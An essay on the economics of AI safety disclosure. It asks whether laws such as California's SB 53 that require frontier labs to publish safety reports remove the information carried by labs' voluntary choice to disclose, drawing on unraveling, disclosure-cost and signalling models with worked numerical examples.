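# Does mandating AI lab safety disclosures destroy the information that voluntary disclosures carried?

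## Safety reports, disclosure laws and the two kinds of information they carry

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports on which dangers they tested their models for, what they found and which safeguards they added. For several years labs in the United States and Europe did this voluntarily. California and the European Union now require some of this reporting, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Legislators want the public to know more, but an argument from economics suggests that it could end up knowing less, because a lab's choice to report reveals something about the lab, and a legal requirement removes that choice.

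Suppose two hypothetical labs are each about to release a model. The careful one has spent two months testing whether the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, has paid outsiders to attack its safeguards, and has delayed the launch to repair one that failed. The careless one ran an old set of test questions over a weekend. Nobody outside the labs can see any of this. If disclosure is voluntary, the careful lab publishes a hundred-page report and the careless lab publishes nothing, since any truthful account would embarrass it. A hospital choosing between their products can then infer which lab was more careful without opening the report.

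Then a law requires both labs to publish. Their reports use the same headings, so the hospital has to read them to tell the labs apart. It learns more than it knew before if the careless lab admits to testing for a weekend. But if that lab fills its report with boilerplate, generic text that would be equally true of any firm, the hospital loses its only clue, which was whether a lab chose to publish.

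### What labs publish, and who reads it

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on severe risks across all its models. In it, the lab says which capabilities it would consider too dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that all nine include a duty to write and publish such a framework. A system card gives the test results for a single model and describes its safeguards, and is usually published on the day of release. It is the best-known kind of safety report, a term that also covers model cards, risk reports and any other document in which a lab describes a model's dangers, tests and safeguards. In an incident report, a lab tells a government that something has already gone wrong, for example that it lost control of a model and somebody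 was hurt.

Customers and investors read the public documents to decide which labs to trust with their business or money. Governments read them to decide whether to intervene. Rivals learn from them for free what the lab spent money to find out. The lab's own staff are the most awkward audience, because they can compare the text with what happened inside the lab. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California law protects employees who report a false statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the published framework.

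Four sets of rules govern these documents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), large labs must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from a lab's internal use of its own models, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same publications and state filings from 1 January 2027. The Illinois statute takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and a yearly independent audit don't apply until 2028, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is a voluntary way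 for labs to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories have had to follow it since August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026. They send their frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires them to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

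Much of what the laws require labs to report never reaches customers such as hospitals. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027. Those totals may show how often frontier models go wrong, but customers won't be able to use them to tell which lab to avoid.

### Type, choice and content

Outsiders want to know how careful a lab is, but only the lab knows. Economists call this private fact the lab's type. Here a lab is either careful, like the one that tested for two months, or careless, like the one that tested for a weekend. Real labs fall along a range, and one lab may be strict about weapons and lax about theft of its models, but two types are enough to follow the argument.

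In a separating outcome, the careful lab publishes and the careless one stays silent, so their behaviour reveals their type. In a pooling outcome, both publish or both stay silent, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which is which. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither lab would gain by acting differently, given how readers interpret what it does.

Content information is what readers learn from the text of a report, such as that a model helped testers with four of the ten steps in a weapons recipe. Choice information is what they learn from a lab's decision to report when it could have stayed silent. The hospital had choice information before it opened anything. A legal duty removes choice information about whatever the duty covers. Under SB 53, for example, a lab may meet the reporting duty by including the required facts in its system card. The lab might have published the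 same document voluntarily a year earlier, when the same words would also have carried choice information.

A mandate may have had little choice information to destroy, since labs can all make the same disclosure without a law. The California legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. If every major lab had a framework, readers could learn almost nothing from its existence. But the legislature also complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and New York's lawmakers adopted nearly the same sentence. Choice information consists of this variation between labs, which may help readers tell one lab from another, provided that the careful labs are the ones reporting more.

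A verifiable disclosure is a statement that a lab can withhold but cannot falsify, such as an outside evaluator's signed results. Many of the economic models assume that all disclosures are verifiable. Safety reports are only partly verifiable, because outsiders cannot rerun most of the tests. SB 53 brings them closer to meeting that assumption by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to one million dollars per violation. The law makes an exception for statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith.

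### Bayes' rule, with numbers

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose there are 200 labs, half of them careful. Suppose also that, when free to choose, 90 of the 100 careful labs publish a safety report and 30 of the 100 careless labs do. (The figures are invented.) A reader who sees a report knows that it comes from one of 120 labs, of which 90 are careful, so the probability that this lab is careful rises from 50% to 75%. In symbols:

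$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{careful})\,P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{report})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.6} = 0.75$$

Silence is also evidence. Only 10 of the 80 silent labs are careful, so a reader who sees no report should put the probability that the lab is careful at 12.5%. Once a law makes all 200 labs publish, a report is equally likely to come from either type, and the probability returns to 50%.

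That is before anyone reads the text. Let 80% of careful labs' reports contain detailed test results, against 20% of careless labs' reports. Detail is then four times as likely from a careful lab, and the quick way to apply Bayes' rule is to multiply the odds by that ratio. Under the mandate, even odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Under the voluntary regime the reader can use both clues: publication multiplies the odds by three and detail by four, giving 12 to 1, or about 92%. (This assumes that a lab's reports are equally detailed whether or not the law compels them, which is precisely what later evidence will have to test.)

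A detailed voluntary report is thus the most reassuring thing a reader can find. But the voluntary regime also gives readers nothing to read from 80 labs, so these reports alone don't show which regime informs readers better. A fairer comparison is how often a reader who had to label every lab careful or careless would be right under each regime.

| Regime | How often reports are detailed (careful labs / careless labs) | Labs the reader labels correctly |
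|---|---|---|
| Voluntary; 90% of careful and 30% of careless labs publish | Boilerplate from both | 80% |
| Voluntary; same publication rates | 80% / 20% | 83% |
| Voluntary; half of each type publishes | 80% / 20% | 65% |
| Mandatory | Boilerplate from both | 50% |
| Mandatory | 80% / 20% | 80% |
| Mandatory | 90% / 10% | 90% |

With the original publication rates, the reader loses three percentage points if a mandate leaves the text of the reports unchanged and 33 if it turns the text into boilerplate, but gains seven if it makes the text more informative. If careful and careless labs had instead been equally likely to publish, a lab's silence would have carried no information, and the reader would gain 15 points from the mandate even if no report improved.

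### Two opposed claims

The case against a mandate is that it makes careful and careless labs look alike, because a careless lab can fill in whatever headings the law prescribes. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* supplies the main premise, which is that SB 53 requires labs to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works, does not define an adequate risk assessment, and does not stop a lab from releasing a model that fails the lab's own tests. The essay is concerned that disclosure will not prevent a catastrophe, which is a separate question, since a report can inform its readers fully without changing anyone's conduct. But the same premise supports the case against a mandate. If description is enough to comply, careful and careless labs can both supply it, and the careful lab may stop funding work that readers no longer notice.

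Supporters of a mandate argue that outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent lab is hiding a bad result or just hasn't written up its work, so a careless lab may lose very little by staying silent. If labs must publish and are penalised for false statements, a careless lab has to admit its carelessness, lie and risk a fine, or start testing properly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, present the law as a way of generating evidence about AI risk, in which companies disclose and government bodies check their claims. The case for a mandate depends heavily on that checking. The Stanford essay expresses doubt that a fine of one million dollars will trouble companies of this size, and if it doesn't, lying is a more attractive option than supporters assume.

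Both camps could be right, one about choice information and the other about content. They disagree about two quantities in the example above that definitions can't settle: how much a lab's silence revealed before the law, and how much the two types' reports differ after it.

### What a mandate can change

A mandate requires reports from large labs that would otherwise have stayed silent. SB 53's full requirements apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Publishing a full risk assessment is still voluntary for them, and therefore still informative. The same is true of anything a large lab publishes beyond the legal minimum.

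A mandate also changes what the reports contain. The threat of a penalty can make a lab's lawyers insist on accuracy, or on sentences too vague to be false. SB 53 lets labs redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

The least visible change is in what labs test for. SB 53 requires a lab to summarize the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so a lab that plans fewer tests will have fewer results to summarize. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the lab to comply with its framework and to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but the lab still writes the framework. When reporting was voluntary, a lab could test for a danger, find it and keep the result to itself. A duty to summarize results removes that option, which gives a lab that fears bad results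 a reason not to run the test.

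## Unraveling: when silence already gives the careless away

In the invented example above, 30 of the 100 careless labs published a report and 10 of the 100 careful labs did not. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions neither group should exist, and Paul Milgrom independently proved the same thing that year. Under those conditions, every seller whose product is better than the worst possible one discloses its quality, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling. If it holds for frontier labs, readers can already identify the careless ones and would learn nothing new from a mandate.

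### Four grades of lab

Suppose an outside inspector grades every lab's safety work from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the four grades are equally common. Each lab knows its own grade. It can publish the inspector's certificate or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. Customers pay more to labs they believe have higher grades, so every lab wants customers to believe its grade is as high as possible.

At first, all the labs are silent. A reader who knows nothing about a lab assumes the average grade, which is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. That estimate is too low for a lab with grade 4, so it publishes its certificate. (A lab with grade 3 would gain from publishing too, but the steps are easier to follow one grade at a time.) Readers now know that no silent lab has grade 4, so they lower their estimate for the rest.

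| Grades still silent | Grade readers assume for a silent lab | Who gains most by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Grade 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

A lab with grade 1 can publish or not, since readers will conclude that its grade is 1 either way. The labs don't actually have to go through these rounds, because a lab with grade 2 can work out in advance where the reasoning ends and publish at once.

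The same thing happens on a finer scale. Jiang, in *Communication games between managers and market*, a set of lecture slides, takes firms whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The market first prices a silent firm at 1/2, then at 1/4, then at 1/8, as the better half of the silent firms keeps leaving. To find where this stops, let $v^*$ be the value of the best firm that stays silent. That firm must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns it $v^*$, and silence, which earns it the average value of the silent firms:

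$$v^* = E[v \mid v \le v^*]$$

If values are evenly spread, the right-hand side is $v^*/2$, so the equation holds only if $v^* = 0$. The best firm in any silent group is above the group's average, so it wants to disclose.

Unraveling doesn't require competition. Grossman was mainly interested in a monopolist selling a new product to people who will never buy from it again, because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead. His example is a box that could hold anything from no apples to 100. If the seller truthfully writes "at least six" on the box, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

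His proof allows a seller to announce any set of possible qualities, provided that the true one is among them. Write $D$ for the announced set, $p(D)$ for the price buyers then offer, and $p_i$ for the price of a product that they know to have quality $i$. A seller can always state its exact quality and collect $p_i$, so it will announce something vaguer only if

$$p(D) \ge p_i$$

This has to be true for every seller who announces $D$, including the best. But buyers who face a mixture of qualities won't pay the full price of the best one. So sellers of different quality can't make the same announcement, and each announcement reveals its seller's quality.

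### What a mandate would change if unraveling held

If a law required every lab in the example to publish its certificate, the only new certificates would come from the grade 1 labs, which readers had already identified. Readers could no longer learn anything from the other labs' choice to publish, but they would lose nothing, because the certificates contain the same fact. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) conclude that a mandate that costs anything is wasteful and unnecessary in this situation.

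Grossman assumed that sellers tell the truth so that he could isolate what a duty to disclose adds to a law against lying. Under his conditions, the duty adds nothing. SB 53 both bans false statements and imposes a duty to publish, so if frontier labs met his conditions, California could have kept the ban and dropped the duty.

The reasoning about the apple box also applies to the fear that labs will publish boilerplate. Suppose a law makes every lab publish something, and a careless lab writes that it "conducted extensive testing for biological risks". A sceptical reader assumes the weakest testing that the sentence could truthfully describe, perhaps an old set of questions run over a weekend. A careful lab then has a reason to give details, just as it had a reason to publish before the law. Readers now learn from a lab's vagueness what they used to learn from its silence. A mandate can't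 destroy much information in this way as long as labs are free to say more than the law requires and readers judge vague reports as harshly as they judged missing ones.

### Do safety reports meet the conditions?

The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that claims can be verified, and that the lab is known to have the information. It also assumes that readers are sceptical of silence and all want the same thing. Only four years after Grossman's paper, Farrell's *Voluntary disclosure* (1985) examined how robust the result is, and Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions whose failure could stop the unraveling. Disclosure may not be free for labs, because publishing gives rivals useful knowledge. Readers also may not know whether a lab has the information, because a lab that never ran a test has no result to report.

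Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check. Safety reports contain both kinds of claim. Outsiders can check how many test questions a model answered correctly if they can rerun the test, but they can't check a lab's assurance that its safeguards are robust.

A careless lab could have published boasts about its safety before the law required a report. If it stayed silent, something must have deterred it, such as the expense or the risk that its own staff would contradict it. Opponents who say a mandate does harm because careless labs will fill their reports with boasts have to explain what that deterrent was and why the law removes it.

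Where buyers can't check quality, Grossman suggests that the seller instead offer a warranty against an event buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. If buyers dislike risk, a seller who offers less than full cover reveals that it expects breakdowns. Warranties could work for ordinary AI failures, such as a billing assistant that overcharges patients, but they work badly for the dangers that safety reports are mostly about. No lab could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so buyers would learn little from a promise to do so.

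Readers can hold a missing test against a lab only if they know the test exists. Dranove and Jin note that sellers may hide their ratings if consumers are unaware of them, and that restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it. Governments and AI researchers know roughly what a thorough report contains and may interpret an omission correctly, but most customers, such as hospitals, would not notice it.

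Labs will take advantage of trusting readers. Return to the four grades, and suppose that customers with three quarters of the spending ignore silence and assume that any silent lab is average, at 2.5. The remaining quarter reason correctly. If the labs with grades 1 and 2 both keep quiet, the sceptical customers value them at 1.5, and the overall value of silence is

$$0.75 \times 2.5 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 2.25$$

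A lab with grade 2 would get only 2 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the unraveling stops at grade 3. A mandate now shows the trusting customers that they were overrating half the labs, and lets the sceptical ones tell grade 1 from grade 2.

Readers of safety reports also want different things. Suppose a lab finds that its model is exceptionally good at discovering flaws in software. A security company might pay extra for that, and a regulator might try to delay the release. Finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng analyse this kind of problem in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In their example, a firm knows how variable its cash flow is but doesn't know whether investors like variability. A firm with an extreme figure takes a large risk by disclosing it. If it stays silent, investors know only that its figure is very high or very low, so they offer a price based on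 an average of the two, and that price is much the same whatever their tastes. A risk-averse firm with an extreme figure therefore stays silent, and only firms with middling figures disclose.

Uncertainty about the audience produces this result only if firms also dislike risk. If they cared only about their average payoff, one could still rank them by how much they gained from disclosure, and the unraveling would proceed down that ranking. Bond and Zeng cite a study which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, though famous schools may have no need to advertise. If frontier labs behave the same way, a reader who takes silence for carelessness will misjudge some of the best, and a mandate would reveal the extreme results that such a reader most needs to see.

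Some motives for silence are common to a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, all of whom were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A careful lab that described how close its model came to helping with a weapon could frighten customers away from frontier models in general, including its own. A firm with good results today may also fear that disclosing them will oblige it to disclose worse ones later. When careful labs keep quiet for reasons like these, they look the same as careless labs, so the choice to disclose carries less information for a mandate to destroy.

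### Evidence from salad dressing

Nutrition labels in the United States were voluntary until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory on most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined the labels on salad dressings with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Shoppers could therefore infer that a dressing without a label was not low-fat, as the theory predicts.

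But the unraveling had stopped partway. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so shoppers couldn't tell the moderately fatty ones from the extremely fatty ones. When the law required labels on all dressings, sales of the fattiest fell significantly. Sales would not have fallen if shoppers had already assumed that any unlabelled dressing was extremely fatty.

The mandate thus added information even though labels were cheap and credible and shoppers could already learn something from a maker's choice to use one. Its success doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the law required a comparable number. Shoppers lost the clue that a voluntary label had given them, but they got the fat content of every bottle in the same units. A law that only required each maker to describe its approach to fat would have removed the same clue and might have given them little in return.

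The fall in sales also doesn't show why the unraveling stopped. Shoppers may have been too trusting, or the makers of moderately fatty dressings may have had some other reason not to label them. Laboratory experiments are better at separating these explanations.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver acted on what the sender did or didn't disclose. They also asked both sides what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough and judged the withheld information to be more favourable than it was. If receivers had been fully sceptical, no sender would have gained by withholding anything.

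How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they were right. Labs that sell to trusting customers would have the same reason to withhold mediocre results, and a mandate would take that option away.

The receivers trusted silence too much when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people may learn to distrust it if they keep finding out what was withheld. Buyers of AI systems seldom get such feedback. A lab that failed to test its model for weapons risk may sell it for years without anyone finding out, because the kind of disaster that would expose the omission is rare.

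A milder remedy than a mandate is to help customers interpret silence, as an article on voluntary disclosure in VoxEU, an economics site, advises policymakers to do. For AI, a government could list the tests that a thorough safety report contains and, for each one, name the labs that have not published it. Labs could still choose what to disclose, and customers would learn more from their choices. But this would do nothing about labs that stay silent because they fear how different audiences will react.

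### A market for AI systems, with and without disclosure

Compulsory disclosure helps only if people can use the information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

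Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was useful but incomplete, because a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems despite having poor training data. A final group of 30 people, for whom nine in ten systems were lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the training data.

People without information picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. They learned little over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Accuracy scores helped, but less as the number of lemons rose. The last column of the table converts the participants' earnings into correct answers.

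| Good systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw only the accuracy score delegated no more decisions than people who saw nothing, but they did better because they chose better systems. In the worst market, participants who saw both pieces of information got about three more answers right out of ten than those who saw neither. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten and were unlikely to match it themselves.

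Sellers in this market didn't decide whether to disclose, because Erlei and colleagues fixed what each group saw. The experiment therefore can't show whether unraveling would occur among AI companies. It does show how ordinary people use compulsory disclosures, though under much easier conditions than readers of a system card face. The ratings were always true, and full disclosure consisted of only two ratings.

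The value of one compulsory test result to a legislature depends on how many careless labs can pass the test. Customers can use a single comparable score to avoid many of the careless labs if most labs are careful. But when most are careless, those that pass can outnumber the careful ones, as the lemons with high scores outnumbered the one good system three to one. Customers then need a second measure that the careless labs fail.

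## Costs and excuses: why some labs stay silent

Unraveling stops before every lab has disclosed if publishing has drawbacks for a lab, or if readers can't tell whether a silent lab has anything to publish. Economists modeled each obstacle in the 1980s. In both models silence is a sign of low quality, but the models differ on what a mandate would add. Neither fits the AI industry perfectly, because the biggest drawback of a safety report may be that competitors learn from it, and the leading labs have the most to lose from that.

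### When publishing costs something

In this model, each lab has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and customers pay each lab exactly what they believe its quality to be. Reports are verifiable, but publishing one costs $c$, which might cover an outside evaluator's fee and the time of staff and lawyers. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) analysed this case, and Smith derives the result in a few lines in a set of Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

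A lab of quality $v$ gets $v - c$ if it publishes. If it keeps quiet, it gets the average quality of all the silent labs. Better labs gain more from publishing, so there is a threshold $t$ above which labs publish and below which they don't. A lab exactly at the threshold gets the same either way:

$$t - c = E[v \mid v \le t]$$

When quality is evenly spread, the right-hand side is $t/2$, so $t = 2c$. At a cost of 0.2, labs above 0.4 publish. The other 40% stay silent, and customers value each of them at 0.2. A lab at 0.35 would like customers to know its quality, but it would have only 0.15 left after paying for the report, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. If the cost reaches 0.5, even a perfect lab gains nothing by publishing, because customers would value it at the average of 0.5 if it stayed silent.

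Now suppose a law makes every lab publish. Readers already had reports from the labs above 0.4, so they lose no information about those. They knew only that the silent labs' quality was between 0 and 0.4, and their estimate of 0.2 was off by 0.1 on average. The mandate corrects that error but costs each previously silent lab 0.2. Correcting it isn't worth the cost if the readers are hospitals that would never buy from a lab below 0.4 anyway, but it may be for a regulator trying to find the labs below 0.1.

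Even a law that accepted boilerplate would do no harm here, as long as labs above 0.4 could still publish verifiable results at the same cost and readers still looked for them.

Smith points out that firms, on average, get no return on what they spend on disclosure. Customers value the average lab at 0.5 with or without reports, so reporting only moves revenue from worse labs to better ones, and every lab that publishes also pays 0.2. Labs as a group would prefer a binding agreement never to publish. Society may not lose the full 0.2, depending on where the cost goes. An evaluator's fee pays for work that somebody has to do, but a lab's loss to its rivals may be partly a gain for the rivals and their customers.

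The same kind of threshold appears when senders privately know how old their information is. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, find that people pay to certify fresh information but keep quiet if it is stale enough. A lab that last ran its tests a year ago might keep quiet for the same reason.

### When a lab may have nothing to report

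Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) made publishing free again but supposed that some firms have no results and can't prove it. Take 200 labs, of which 100 have no results. The other 100 know their quality and keep quiet if it is below some threshold $t$, so there are $100t$ of them hiding bad results, with an average quality of $t/2$. The labs without results have an average quality of 0.5. A lab at the threshold must again do equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, so $t$ equals the average quality of all the silent labs:

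$$t = \frac{100 \times 0.5 + 100t \times t/2}{100 + 100t}$$

This simplifies to $t^2 + 2t - 1 = 0$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. So 59 labs publish, and 41 hide bad results by staying silent like the 100 labs that have no results. Readers value every silent lab at 0.41, which is about twice what the hiding labs deserve on average and less than what the labs without results deserve.

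As more labs have results, the range of results worth hiding shrinks. If only one lab in ten lacked results, the threshold would fall to 0.24. Smith proves that the threshold is always below the average quality, so only labs with below-average results can gain by hiding them.

The two thresholds, 0.40 and 0.41, are nearly the same, but a mandate works differently in the two cases. A duty to publish results doesn't affect a lab that has none, and a lab with bad results can claim to have none. The mandate changes nothing unless inspectors can find out what a lab has on file. If they can, all 41 hidden results come out, and readers raise their estimate of the remaining silent labs to 0.5. California's protection for employees who report false statements helps, as does its rule that a lab must follow its own published framework, because a lab that promised to run a test can't easily claim to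 have no result.

In Dye's model, labs also lack results only by chance. A frontier lab usually lacks a result because it chose not to run the test, and careless labs probably make that choice more often. If the labs without results had an average quality of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the disclosure threshold would fall to about 0.26, because a lab gains less by hiding among careless labs than among average ones.

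Smith suggests using the cost model when outsiders know that a firm has the information, and Dye's model when results arrive at unpredictable times, as they do from drug trials. Analyzing safety reports requires both. If a lab published weapons test results for its last AI model but omits them for the next, readers can reasonably assume that the new results exist. But they can't know whether the lab tested for a danger that no one had tested for before.

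### Telling a cost from an excuse

Labs differ in what a report would cost them, and outsiders can't see the difference. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) build a model in which each firm has its own disclosure cost, which only it knows. If every firm has the same cost, the model becomes that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, it becomes Dye's, where an infinite cost represents having no results to publish.

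Suppose each lab's cost of publishing is private, with half of the labs facing no cost and the other half a cost of 0.4, so that the average is still 0.2. Let $P$ be the value readers put on a silent lab. Labs with no cost publish if their quality is above $P$, and the others publish only if it is above $P + 0.4$. Setting $P$ equal to the average quality of the silent labs gives about 0.28. Now 48% of labs stay silent, compared with 40% when every lab had a cost of 0.2. A lab of quality 0.65 may stay silent while a lab of quality 0.3 publishes, so a reader who takes silence as a bad sign will misjudge many individual labs, even though silent labs are worse on average.

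More labs stay silent because readers give each silent lab some benefit of the doubt. Bertomeu and colleagues prove a version of this for costs that follow a bell curve. In that case, more uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large enough.

In the example, 29% of the silent labs could have published for nothing and are using other labs' costs as an excuse. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies make a similar excuse about the algorithms they use for decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that claims trade secrecy may have a real secret, or it may be hiding bias or poor design. Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to start with facts that reveal little to competitors, such as how often an algorithm is wrong and for which groups of people, and to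 demand more from companies whose figures look bad.

Checking excuses can lead labs with a genuine cost to publish less. Suppose an inspector could verify which labs really face the cost of 0.4. All the labs without that cost would have to publish, because they could no longer pass for labs that have it. The labs with the cost would publish only above 0.8, instead of 0.68, because their silence would no longer look suspicious. Overall silence would still fall, from 48% to 40%. SB 53 requires labs to justify what they redact, which could have a similar effect if somebody checks the justifications.

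Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that did or didn't forecast their own earnings. The older models predict that no firm discloses news below its threshold, yet companies often forecast disappointing earnings. The estimated cost of a forecast averages 1.8 standard deviations of the earnings surprise, with a spread of 4.0. Taken literally, those figures imply that about a third of firms have a negative cost, meaning they would lose something by staying silent, possibly because they fear a lawsuit. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. That assumption would be hard to defend for AI labs, because the lab with the most impressive model may also have the most to hide.

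A substantial disclosure cost doesn't always stop unraveling. If a few firms are extremely bad, buyers value silent firms so little that all the others disclose despite the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example of this in which all firms disclose as long as the cost is below about 0.7 standard deviations of quality. Frontier labs might fit this pattern if the worst of them could cause a catastrophe. But a hospital choosing a billing assistant has little reason to deduct the expected cost of a pandemic from the price it will pay, so it would be much less suspicious of silent labs.

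### What a warning tells rivals

Proprietary cost is the loss a lab suffers when rivals learn from what it publishes. Smith warns against treating it as a fixed number because it depends on the news. A lab benefits from announcing a success that makes rivals give up, but attracts competition if the success shows them that a market is worth entering. Smith cites Wagenhofer (1990), who studied a firm facing an opponent that is more likely to attack after good news, and found equilibria in which firms with middling values disclose them while the best and worst firms stay silent.

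The excuse doesn't always hold. Darrough and Stoughton (1990), also in Smith's survey, found that a firm discloses everything if a new competitor will probably enter the market anyway. By the same reasoning, a lab has little to lose by telling its rivals it is ahead if they are already working as fast as they can.

An episode in April 2026 led to a model of this problem for AI safety. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software with partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft. It had formed the project because its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to Mythos while defenders patched them. With the announcement, Anthropic warned the public but also revealed to every competitor that it could build such a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI,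 accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models this as a game between two labs. Lab A tests its model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. Advanced labs find dangers more often. Lab A can publish a warning only if it has evidence, but it can stay silent either way. The warning proves the danger without directly revealing lab A's progress. Defenders respond by patching software, which makes an accident less likely.

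Lab B sees whether lab A has issued a warning, then decides whether to bring forward its next round of research. Lab B gains more from accelerating if lab A is advanced, because lab A then has a valuable lead to contest. Accelerating is also riskier once the danger is confirmed, since both labs would suffer in an accident. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with evidence are advanced, and after a warning lab B gains by accelerating only if the probability that lab A is advanced is at least 60%. Acceleration reduces an advanced lab's payoff by 3 and any other lab's by 1. A warning brings lab A a benefit of 4, minus a reporting cost that varies between 0 and 12.

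Suppose lab B accelerated after every warning. An advanced lab would then warn only if its reporting cost was below 1, and any other lab would warn if its cost was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would come from advanced labs, so lab B would do better not to accelerate. But if lab B never accelerated, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and lab B would do better to accelerate. In equilibrium, lab B accelerates after 61% of warnings. This deters just enough advanced labs from warning to lower their share of warnings to 60%, where lab B is indifferent between accelerating and not.

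As a result, 18% of advanced labs with evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. When two labs have identical evidence and the same reporting cost of 3, the less advanced one warns, while the advanced one keeps quiet to protect its lead. Both are equally careful, so a reader who takes silence for carelessness would be penalising the advanced lab for being ahead.

How strongly silence suggests that a lab is in the lead depends on what else the reader knows. Ding's figures imply that if a reader learns, perhaps from a leak, that a silent lab has found a danger, the probability that the lab is advanced is 73%, higher than for a lab that warned. Without that knowledge, the probability is only 20%, because most silent labs in the example found nothing, and labs that find nothing are rarely advanced. The prediction reverses if the lead is too large to close, because news of it would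 then discourage lab B, and advanced labs would be more eager to publish.

The Mythos episode illustrates the dilemma but doesn't test the prediction. Anthropic published benchmark results as well as a warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress. OpenAI expanded its own access programme for security teams a week later, but that programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that labs react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

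### Rewarding warnings, or sending them privately

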